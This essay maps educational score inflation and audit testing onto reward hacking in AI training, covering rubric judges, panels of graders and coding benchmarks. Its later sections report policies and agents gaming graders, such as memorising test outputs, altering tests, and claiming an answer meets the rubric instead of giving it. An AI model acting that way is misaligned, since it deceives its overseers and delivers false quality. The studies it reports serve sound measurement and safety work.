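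Questions on the same standard were also alike. Over five years, New York set 12 questions on applying percentages, and 11 of them gave pupils an amount and a percentage and asked for either the product or the new total. Four of the five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation asked which of four numbers was largest. A pupil who doesn't know what an exponent is can answer these by picking the number with the largest exponent and, if there is a tie, the one with the largest number in front.

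Test developers use similar questions from year to year because new kinds of question cost more, surprises on an important test bring complaints from parents and teachers, and similar questions make comparisons between years less noisy. Koretz objects that when people are under pressure to raise scores, this repetition makes the comparisons more precise but also biased. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that matching the test to official standards doesn't solve the problem. Every question can match a standard while the test as a whole favours some standards, and some ways of asking about them, over others.

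### When is it coaching?

The same Massachusetts book taught a "third side rule", that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. A pupil who learns this rule has learned some geometry. Koretz and Béguin would still count the lesson as coaching if the teacher picked the rule over many equally important ones because it often came up on the test. They concede that the line between reallocation and coaching is sometimes vague. In Messick's terms, a lesson like this exploits underrepresentation more than irrelevant variance, even though it counts as coaching.

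Reallocation and coaching do not always inflate scores. Moving time from a minor topic to a major one can be good teaching. If a test's format is so strange that pupils who know the mathematics get lost, some practice with the format removes construct-irrelevant difficulty and makes the scores more accurate.

Whether a practice inflates scores also depends on what people conclude from them. Massachusetts used to give pupils the formula for the volume of a box on its test and usually asked about full boxes. Singapore's examination for sixth-graders required pupils to recall the formula and apply it to partly filled containers. Drilling pupils on full boxes would be harmless if everyone took the Massachusetts score to mean only that pupils could use a formula they were given, but would inflate the score if employers took it to mean that pupils could solve practical problems about volume.

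### A district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district had used one commercial test (called Test C in the study) until 1986, then switched to another (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, chosen at random from the sampled schools.

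The results are in grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil in the third month of fourth grade, and the national median for third-graders at the time of testing was 3.7.

| Mathematics score of the median school | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C as the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987, first year of Test B | 3.7 |
| 1990, fourth year of Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C given by the researchers | 3.83 |

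The fall in 1987 is weak evidence on its own, because Test B compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. But the first and last rows use the same test and the same national sample, and show a fall of about four months of schooling. When the researchers adjusted the 1990 result for Test C to a newer national sample, it fell to 3.7, about six months below the result for Test B. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one.

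Lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably wasn't the explanation. The researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, and scores came within one month of the district's own results. The extra practice may still have hidden a small effect of lower effort.

The researchers also wrote a new test that matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum but used different kinds of questions, some open-ended. Pupils in two other districts took it too, so the researchers could adjust for its greater difficulty. Even after this adjustment, the district's pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than they did on Test B.

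The other evidence on reading was less consistent. The median school's reading score on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but its 1990 scores on the two tests were about the same. Scores on Test B had never recovered from the change, so they may have been little inflated.

The researchers randomly assigned schools to different tests, not to different amounts of pressure. The study is therefore good evidence that the gains didn't carry over to other tests, but it can't show directly what the teachers had done.

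In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, the testing researcher Richard Phelps argues that the evidence that test preparation inflates scores is weak, and he puts more blame on cheating and lax security. The title refers to a scandal of the 1980s, when the physician John Cannell found that nearly all American states were reporting above-average scores. Phelps also argues that high stakes can't have been the cause, because the tests Cannell examined were not high-stakes.

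Part of this dispute is about the word "stakes". Koretz counts any strong pressure to raise scores as stakes, and says that teachers in the 1991 district felt such pressure without facing formal penalties. Cheating is an unlikely explanation for the gap in that district. If teachers had leaked the questions or corrected the answer sheets, scores should have dropped when the researchers gave pupils the parallel version of Test B, which had different questions, but they barely moved.

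### State tests and the national assessment

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and carries little reward or penalty for their schools. Researchers often use it as an audit test, meaning a second test of similar content that few people prepare for. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on both NAEP and the test that carries rewards.

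In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward or penalise schools according to their scores on a state test. It is an unusually good case because the legislature required the test to reflect NAEP's content frameworks. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test and not at all on NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. After three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

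Kentucky's test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so avoiding multiple-choice questions didn't prevent the problem. The mathematics results suggest that some of the gain was real. In 2000, Klein, Hamilton, McCaffrey and Stecher found a similar gap in Texas. Researchers comparing many states found that such gaps were common but not universal.

Riehl and Welch (2022), in *Accountability, test prep incentives, and the design of math and English exams*, examined the exams that six states gave in grades 3 to 8. For pupils close to the "proficient" mark, mathematics exams typically measured ability more precisely than English exams, which gave teachers more reason to prepare pupils for mathematics.

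Precision matters because it makes the result of preparation more certain. Suppose a pupil's expected score is two marks below the pass mark and preparation would raise it to two marks above. If luck typically shifts scores by two marks, preparation raises her chance of passing from 16 to 84 percent. If luck shifts them by four marks, it raises the chance only from 31 to 69 percent. A more reliable test can therefore be more tempting to prepare for. Riehl and Welch's finding concerns this temptation and doesn't measure score inflation.

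### Planting unfamiliar questions

Separate audit tests have practical drawbacks. NAEP covers only three grades and not every year, and pupils may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. Koretz and Béguin proposed self-monitoring assessments, which place audit questions inside the high-stakes test. Some audit questions cover important content that the test normally omits, to detect reallocation. Others cover familiar content in an unfamiliar style, to detect coaching. If pupils do much better on the ordinary questions than their audit results would predict, the scores may be inflated.

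If the developers include the audit questions from the first year, they can measure the questions' difficulty relative to the ordinary ones before anyone has prepared for either. But they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. If they wait two or three years, they can target the patterns that have appeared, but they can no longer get a baseline unaffected by preparation.

States usually put different years' scores on a common scale by repeating a small set of secret questions. If pupils improve on these, the state concludes that they know more. But the repeated questions resemble the rest of the test, so preparation makes them easier too, and the common scale includes the resulting inflation.

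Audit questions introduced late can still show differences between schools. Suppose pupils at one school answer 70 percent of ordinary questions and 58 percent of audit questions correctly, while pupils at another answer 64 and 60 percent correctly. Some of each gap may exist because the audit questions are harder. But if the added difficulty is the same for both schools, it can't explain why the first gap is 12 points and the second only 4. The comparison suggests more inflation at the first school but doesn't show the total amount at either.

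*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found inflation. The conditions made inflation much harder to detect, but the audit questions often worked as expected. The gap in performance between ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had scored just below the proficient mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. Several other comparisons found nothing, and it remains unclear how different an audit question has to be from an ordinary one.

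### Does the audit test measure the same thing?

A school accused of inflation can reply that the audit test measures a different construct. A panel convened by NAEP's governing board took a similar view in 2001. It recommended accepting any growth on NAEP as confirmation of growth on a state's test, since the two could differ in format, difficulty and other respects. Larger gains on the state test would be a concern only if such differences couldn't explain them.

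Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel confused the construct with the design of the state's test. Nobody wants pupils to know mathematics only in one format, so it counts against a gain if it disappears when the format changes. Koretz gives the example of an employer near Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three places may have different official standards, but the employer expects the same mathematics from all the school-leavers.

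This answers the objection about format better than the one about content. Two tests can cover different topics for good reasons, and their scores can then diverge without any pressure to raise them. During the 1970s, Iowa eighth graders' scores on one low-stakes test fell nearly twice as fast as the same cohorts' scores on another low-stakes test in ninth grade. Koretz says that such large differences are rare when stakes are low, but they mean that a moderate gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation.

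The objection is weakest in the two cases described in most detail. Kentucky's legislature had chosen NAEP's frameworks as the model for the state test, and the urban district had used Test C as its own measure of achievement only four years before. In the pilot trials, the gap depended on whether a pupil had just missed the proficient mark the previous year. There would be no obvious reason for this if the audit questions merely tested other mathematics, but teachers under pressure to get more pupils over the mark would have good reason to concentrate on those who had just missed it.

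## How do these terms apply to the reward that trains an AI model?

Most testing terms have a direct counterpart in AI training. One difference is that a training algorithm can't refuse to teach to the test, as a teacher under pressure to raise scores still can.

| Educational testing | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Construct | Intended task quality |
| Examinee | The policy |
| Test | The environment (requests, files and tools) together with its grader |
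| Score | The reward |
| Test-wiseness | The policy's skill at satisfying graders |
| Construct-irrelevant easiness | Wrong approvals |
| Construct-irrelevant difficulty | Wrong rejections |
| Construct underrepresentation | Missing checks |
| Random error | Luck in a single grading |

A school test compares the scores of different pupils, while training mostly compares the scores of one policy's different answers to the same request. If a judge gives all of those answers the same bonus, it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. A wrong approval counts as construct-irrelevant easiness if the judge would make it again, and as random error if not.

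Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise, which is the same split as X = Q + G + e. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term during training while average quality stays level or falls. This definition excludes a policy whose average quality and average bias term both rise.

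### Errors in the grading and gaps in the rubric

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some points. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total points that the answer earns.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges get individual criteria wrong. They used a small model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science requests, and took the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference.

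| Percent of all verdicts | Wrong approvals, medical | Wrong rejections, medical | Wrong approvals, science | Wrong rejections, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All three judges made more wrong approvals than wrong rejections, and the weakest made hardly any wrong rejections. If a judge wrongly rejects a good explanation, the policy may still earn the point by rewording it, but wrongly approving a vague explanation reinforces an easier way to earn the point.

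Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong approvals from four training runs. In 36 percent of them, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer did not state or support. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic.

A better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric fails to check. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical requests with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had the three stronger models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The three preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised the policy's score by 1.07 for completeness but lowered it by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10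 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 percent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

The models that judged without a rubric may also have favored irrelevant features, such as short answers, so the 78.4 percent can't be taken as an exact measure of the damage. But the loss of factual correctness would count as damage under any reasonable definition of good medical advice.

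Mahmoud and colleagues call the two problems verifier failure and rubric-design limitations. These problems correspond closely to Messick's two threats, but not exactly, because irrelevant variance can also come from the rubric. For example, a rubric that awards points for an unnecessary disclaimer would add irrelevant variance even with a perfect judge.

### How much of a high reward comes from quality?

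Suppose quality contributes 60 to the variance in the rewards for a policy's outputs, the grader's preferences contribute 30, and luck contributes 10. The three parts are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve. One output scores 20 points above average.

On average, each part contributes to the 20 points in proportion to its share of the variance. To predict quality from the score, multiply the distance above average by the covariance of Q and X, which is again 60, then divide by the variance of X:

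expected quality above average = 60/100 × 20 = 12

The same calculation gives 6 points for the grader's preferences and 2 for luck. These are averages over many outputs with that score. For a single output, quality's contribution has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so it lies between 7 and 17 points about two thirds of the time.

Grading the selected outputs again shows part of this split. If the same grader scores them, only the 2 points from luck disappear. If an unrelated grader scores them, meaning one that responds to quality in the same way but has different preferences, the 6 points disappear too.

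| Grading of the selected outputs | Average score above the mean |
|---|---|
| Original score | 20 |
| Same grader again | 18 |
| Unrelated grader | 12 |

A developer who regraded only with the original grader would find 90 percent of the advantage intact and might conclude that nearly all of it was real.

Stricter selection doesn't change the proportions. The best of 100 outputs scores about 25 points above average, and 15 of those points come from quality. So if training only picked out the best of the policy's starting outputs, quality would still rise, but 40 percent of the gain in reward would come from the grader's preferences and luck.

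### Why training can do worse than selection

In real training runs, quality sometimes rises and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical requests, using both the training judge and a stronger, more expensive one to score its answers. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. That score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

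Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve by a fixed amount and couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed. But the policy's answers also became more uniform and formulaic, which suggests it was exploiting the training judge.

The share of the gains that comes from the grader can also grow during training, whereas under simple selection it stays fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues periodically looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical requests. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

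The variances of 60, 30 and 10 describe only the outputs the policy produced at the start, and training changes the outputs. Suppose one starting output in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns 40 extra points from the grader. The phrase adds only 1.6 to the variance, and a sample of 300 outputs would probably not include it. But ordinary outputs almost never score 40 points above average, so about 94 percent of the outputs that score that high contain the phrase.

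Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.2. After 25 rounds it appears in 9 percent of outputs, after 38 rounds in half, and after 51 rounds in 92 percent. The policy seems fine for a long time and then changes quickly, and the phrase's tiny share of the initial variance does not predict this change.

Wang, Hao and colleagues saw this pattern when they built known flaws into a judge. The policy earned a normal score between 0 and 1, plus half a point for a particular feature: certain words, a kindly tone, praise of its own answer, or a fixed three-part format. They tried each feature on two sets of requests. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the feature spread rapidly over the next 100 steps.

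The exception was the three-part format. The policy could produce it only 66 percent of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features, so a shortcut seems to spread faster when it is easier to produce. How soon it starts to spread seems to depend on the quality of the answers it appears in. Self-praise, which tended to occur in worse answers early in training, took over 450 steps to start spreading. The features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones took between 68 and 116 steps.

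A smaller bonus for certain words in medical answers delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. The policy began to exploit a 1-point bonus at step 70, a 0.5-point bonus at step 91 and a 0.3-point bonus at step 133.

Training can do more damage than any selection from the model's starting outputs would. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

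Even so, a policy doesn't always learn to use an available exploit. In the two remaining runs, it never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles that the models could either solve or cheat on by altering the test or the problem. Only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 percent contained cheating. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but by the end two of them cheated more than 96 percent of the time.

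### A policy with nine units of effort

Training moves a policy towards whatever raises reward most cheaply, as an invented example shows. A policy has nine units of effort for each answer, which could be sentences in an answer of limited length. It can spend them on accuracy, on safety warnings or on formatting, or waste them on padding. Each use has diminishing returns, so four units achieve only twice as much as one. The developers value accuracy and warnings twice as much as formatting. The grader gives accuracy and formatting equal weight and has no check for warnings:

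quality = 2√accuracy + 2√warnings + √formatting

reward = 2√accuracy + 2√formatting

| | Accuracy | Warnings | Formatting | Padding | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Midway | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest possible reward | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Highest possible quality | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

At first the policy replaces padding with useful content, and both reward and quality rise. Once the padding is gone, the policy can raise the reward further only by dropping the warnings, which increases reward by about 0.5 and lowers quality by about 1.6. A developer who looked only at the starting outputs would see that less padding goes with higher reward and quality, and would have no reason to expect quality to decline later.

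Of the grader's two faults, the missing check for warnings matters much more than the excess weight on formatting. If the developers add the check with the right weight but leave formatting overweighted, the policy with the highest reward has a quality of 8.7. If they correct the weight on formatting but don't add the check, the policy with the highest reward has a quality of only 6.7.

The example assumes that the same amount of effort has the same effect on accuracy as on formatting. If accuracy needed four times as much effort for the same result, the highest-reward policy would spend 7.2 of its nine units on formatting, even though the grader still weighted the two equally.

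Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. They build on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their model, an aspect of quality that the grader doesn't check never gets more than the ideal amount of effort, and usually gets less. Their model requires only that the policy's outputs look as if it had divided its effort to suit the grader, so the policy doesn't have to plan this.

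Their policy follows a mixture of the grader's weights and the developers' own. With an equal mixture, quality in the nine-unit example would be 8.4. They also compare the trained policy with an ideal one, not with the policy before training, so their proof doesn't rule out training that greatly improves the policy. In the example, even the policy with the highest reward is better than the starting one. Similarly, in one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the policy's score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost only a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

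### Code that passes only the tests it was given

A failure involves irrelevant easiness if the grader was wrong about something it checked, and underrepresentation if its verdicts were right but it never checked something important.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run a set of tests that covered each feature separately. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test needed all three in one query. The agents' code passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. For one agent, Claude Code, the average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage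 points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts.

In these experiments, the agents edited their code, reran the tests and tried again. The test results determined which programs were kept, but no model's weights changed. A test suite used as a reward in training has the same weakness.

If a program joins tables correctly and groups rows correctly but fails when it has to do both, the problem is construct underrepresentation in the visible tests. Their results were accurate for everything they checked, but they didn't check whether the features worked together. Similarly, if a school drops geometry to make time for algebra, the algebra marks are accurate but the overall mathematics mark isn't.

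The relation between task size and the gap supports this conclusion. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Yet the longest tasks, with nine times as much code as the shortest, had about the same number of visible tests, 54 on average compared with 53. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explains only part of the variation, and some short tasks also had difficult interactions.

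One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs and their expected outputs. It couldn't compile anything else, so passing a test didn't show that it supported the feature the test was meant to check. This is construct-irrelevant easiness, and it closely matches Messick's example of a reading test whose passage some pupils already know.

The memorised table fits both categories. The test suite wrongly passed it, and the error went unnoticed because the suite had no fresh inputs. The two faults still need different fixes. Changing the input values in the existing tests would catch the memorised table but not the database that fails on combined queries. To catch that, the developers would have to test combined queries.

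Zhao and colleagues count any gap between results on the visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. Some of that gap must come from ordinary bugs, since an honest programmer can also fail to foresee how two features interact. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on other programming problems, they counted a solution as cheating only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them. The choice of definition affects how much reward hacking a study reports, but the visible score overstates the program's quality in either case.

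### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with rubrics and compared two ways of preparing them for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. In the other, the policy wrote its own answers and was shown which words the larger model gave a high probability at each point.

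After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the first policy often described an answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it said that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The second policy's answer included formulas and got 0.648.

A search for phrases of this kind flagged 75.2 percent of the first policy's answers and 1.7 percent of the second's. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion.

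| | Answers flagged | Original average score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Feedback on its own answers, then reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The regraded answers from the first policy lost 0.57 points on average. The second policy's average could hardly have changed, because the researchers regraded so few of its answers. The table is therefore stronger evidence about the first policy than about the difference between the two policies.

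This is a case of construct-irrelevant easiness, because the rubric already required the derivation and the judge gave credit for one that wasn't there. With better instructions, the same judge withheld much of the credit under the same criteria, so the fault lay in how it applied them. A judge that applied those criteria correctly wouldn't need a separate rule against unsupported claims, so the lack of one doesn't make this a missing check.

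These wrong approvals eventually stopped adding variance. In 41.2 percent of the groups of eight answers to the same question, every answer got full marks. Training then could not use the rubric score to favor one answer in the group over another, even though all eight scores could be far too high.

The first policy may have learned the habit from the answers it imitated. The researchers tried again with a larger model that they had told to write complete answers, without any instruction to maximise the score. This change to the imitated answers removed the first habit, but the new policy learned to write outlines instead. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to discuss performance and provide an example, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

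### A judge that favoured headings and bullet points

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 training runs. Su trained the small model Qwen3-4B on factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge had the reference answer to each question and only had to decide whether Qwen3-4B's answer was correct. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of questions began to climb, going from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

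The policy hadn't learned the answers. In a fixed sample of 150 of these questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3 percent of the policy's answers as correct, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. The policy had begun to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su had the judge grade the same answers five times, it marked an average of 33.1 percent as correct, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The wrong approvals therefore came from a consistent bias in the judge, not from chance.

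Su tested the explanation by asking GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other models' answers without changing the content. On the same questions, the untrained model's judged accuracy rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. GPT-4o might have corrected a few answers while reformatting them. But even if formatting caused the whole rise, the result is still well below the policy's 31.3 percent, so the policy had probably found something more specific that the judge favoured.

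This is the clearest case of construct-irrelevant easiness among the three. The construct was narrow and the judge had the reference answer, so the grading included every necessary check.

The other 15 runs showed nothing similar, including those that trained three other models on the same questions with the same judge. Su later switched to a much shorter prompt for the judge and hasn't seen the problem since. That is weak evidence that the new prompt solved it. If each run had a one-in-sixteen chance of developing the problem, 20 runs in a row would avoid it 28 percent of the time.

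## Can a panel of graders cancel out its members' errors?

When Su had GPT-4o regrade the same answers five times, it approved about the same share each time, so asking it again could not remove its bias. A panel of different judges might do better, because another model may not share GPT-4o's bias toward headings and bullet points. The size of the improvement depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

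### What averaging removes

Suppose five judges score an answer. All five give it 2 extra points for its headings, and one gives it another 5 for a Latin quotation. Averaging the scores reduces the Latin bonus to 1 point but leaves the headings bonus at 2.

Each judge's score is the answer's quality plus a shared error c and a judge-specific error u. Averaging over J judges leaves c unchanged but divides the variance of u by J if the judge-specific errors are uncorrelated.

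Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the result. If every judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of two judges correlate at ρ on average, then:

variance of the panel's error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ)

For five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6, this is σ² × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 0.68σ². Five independent judges would have brought it down to 0.2σ². Dividing σ² by the panel's error variance gives the effective number of judges:

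effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here the developer pays for five judges but gets the error reduction of only 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Ten judges would lower the variance only to 0.64σ², and a hundred to 0.604σ². No panel of this kind can get below 0.6σ², the variance that about 1.7 independent judges would give.

### Why agreement within the panel can't reveal a shared error

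Agreement among judges doesn't reveal the error they share, so developers who take it as a sign that a score is right may be mistaken. Disagreement can be measured as the variance of the J judges' scores for one answer around the panel's average. Afrin and Shihab show that if no judge is stricter than another overall, the expected value of this variance is (J − 1)/J times the variance of the errors specific to each judge, and doesn't depend on the shared error.

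The following panels each have five judges, and every judge is equally accurate on its own.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of specific errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the panel's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If two panels' judges are equally accurate on average, the panel whose judges disagree more will have the more accurate average score, because more of their errors cancel out. Close agreement can mean that the judges share the same errors, but it can also mean that every judge is very good. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell which explanation is true.

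Afrin and Shihab prove that this is a limit on what the scores contain. Suppose three judges give a long answer 8, 7 and 9, and a short one 6, 5 and 7. Perhaps the long answer is 2 points better. Or perhaps the two are equally good and all three judges add 2 points for length. Both explanations predict exactly the same scores, and so the same averages, disagreements and correlations. The proof generalises this by adding any pattern of points h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error:

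score = (quality + h) + (error − h)

Analysis of the panel's scores therefore cannot identify the shared error without an assumption about the errors or evidence from outside the panel.

### How much a search can exploit

An error that the graders share does more harm when a developer uses their scores to choose between answers. If a model writes K answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest panel score, that answer probably won partly because the panel overrated it.

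Afrin and Shihab put a bound on the average overstatement. If v is the variance of the panel's error, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance, then:

average overstatement ≤ √(2v × log K)

The square root of the logarithm comes from how quickly the tails of a bell curve shrink. The chance that one error exceeds t is at most about exp(−t²/2v), so the largest of K errors should be at most roughly the value of t at which K times this chance equals 1. Solving for t gives the bound.

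With errors that correlate at 0.6, the bounds are as follows, in standard deviations of one judge's error:

| Answers to choose from | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.07 | 2.88 |

The bound grows so slowly with the number of answers that doubling its value at 32 answers would take about a million. But five judges lower it by only 18 percent, and even an unlimited number would lower it by at most 23 percent. On average, the chosen answer can also be worse than the best available one by up to twice the bound.

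The bound can be far too low when the condition about large errors is not met. Suppose every judge gives 40 extra points for the rare phrase from the earlier example, which appears in one answer in 1,000, and makes no other error. For 1,000 answers, the formula would give a bound of only 4.7 points. Yet about 63 percent of batches of that size would include the phrase, and an answer containing it would usually win with a score 40 points too high. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the same limits on the judges' errors hold throughout, and they warn that repeated training can break this condition.

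Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models and found modest benefits from a panel. Four models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5 independent graders. They measured the errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes can look like errors shared by the whole panel, so the true number may be higher.

In a cleaner test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and an exact check showed which answers were correct. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, compared with about 37 percent for a perfect selector. The panel beat its individual members by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Five other selection rules, including taking the lowest score and giving less weight to models with correlated errors, did not clearly improve on the plain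 average. The model that wrote the answers got only about 3 percent of them right, so better answers might give different results.

### Separating the trait from the method

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models. If two questionnaires give the same people high scores for honesty, both may be measuring honesty, or both may be measuring a habit of giving flattering answers. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of what it measures and how it measures it. They regarded reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between the two.

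Their solution was to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose a language-model judge and a group of human experts each mark a set of answers for correctness and for clarity. Each set of marks has a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from the quality being marked and 10 from luck. The other 30 comes from superficial features of the answers that raise a grader's marks for both qualities. These features are different for the judge and the experts, and correctness and clarity themselves correlate at 0.2.

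| | Correctness, judge | Clarity, judge | Correctness, experts | Clarity, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Clarity, judge | 0.42 | (0.90) | | |
| Correctness, experts | 0.60 | 0.12 | (0.90) | |
| Clarity, experts | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.42 | (0.90) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. The two values of 0.60 are the correlations between the judge's and the experts' marks for the same quality. Marks for different qualities correlate at 0.12 when they come from different graders and at 0.42 when they come from the same grader. The difference of 0.30 is the method variance.

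Campbell and Fiske wanted marks for the same trait from different methods to correlate more highly than marks for different traits, even when those came from a single method. The invented matrix passes this test, since 0.60 is higher than 0.42, but many real ones failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

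If the experts are replaced by a second language-model judge that shares 20 of the first judge's 30 points of irrelevant variance, the two judges' marks for the same quality correlate at 0.80, although the second judge measures quality no better than the experts did. The correlation between different qualities marked by different graders also rises by 0.20, to 0.32, so the apparent method variance is only 0.10 (0.42 − 0.32).

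Campbell and Fiske recognised that when methods overlap, the level of agreement means little, and a researcher can judge only how far agreement about the same trait exceeds agreement about different traits. That difference is 0.48 with either partner. But the 0.32 could equally mean that clear answers really are more often correct. The two judges' marks can't show which explanation is right, so the matrix needs a grader that works in a different way.

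### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

The evidence suggests that a panel of models from several companies uses methods that overlap a lot, even though they look different. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

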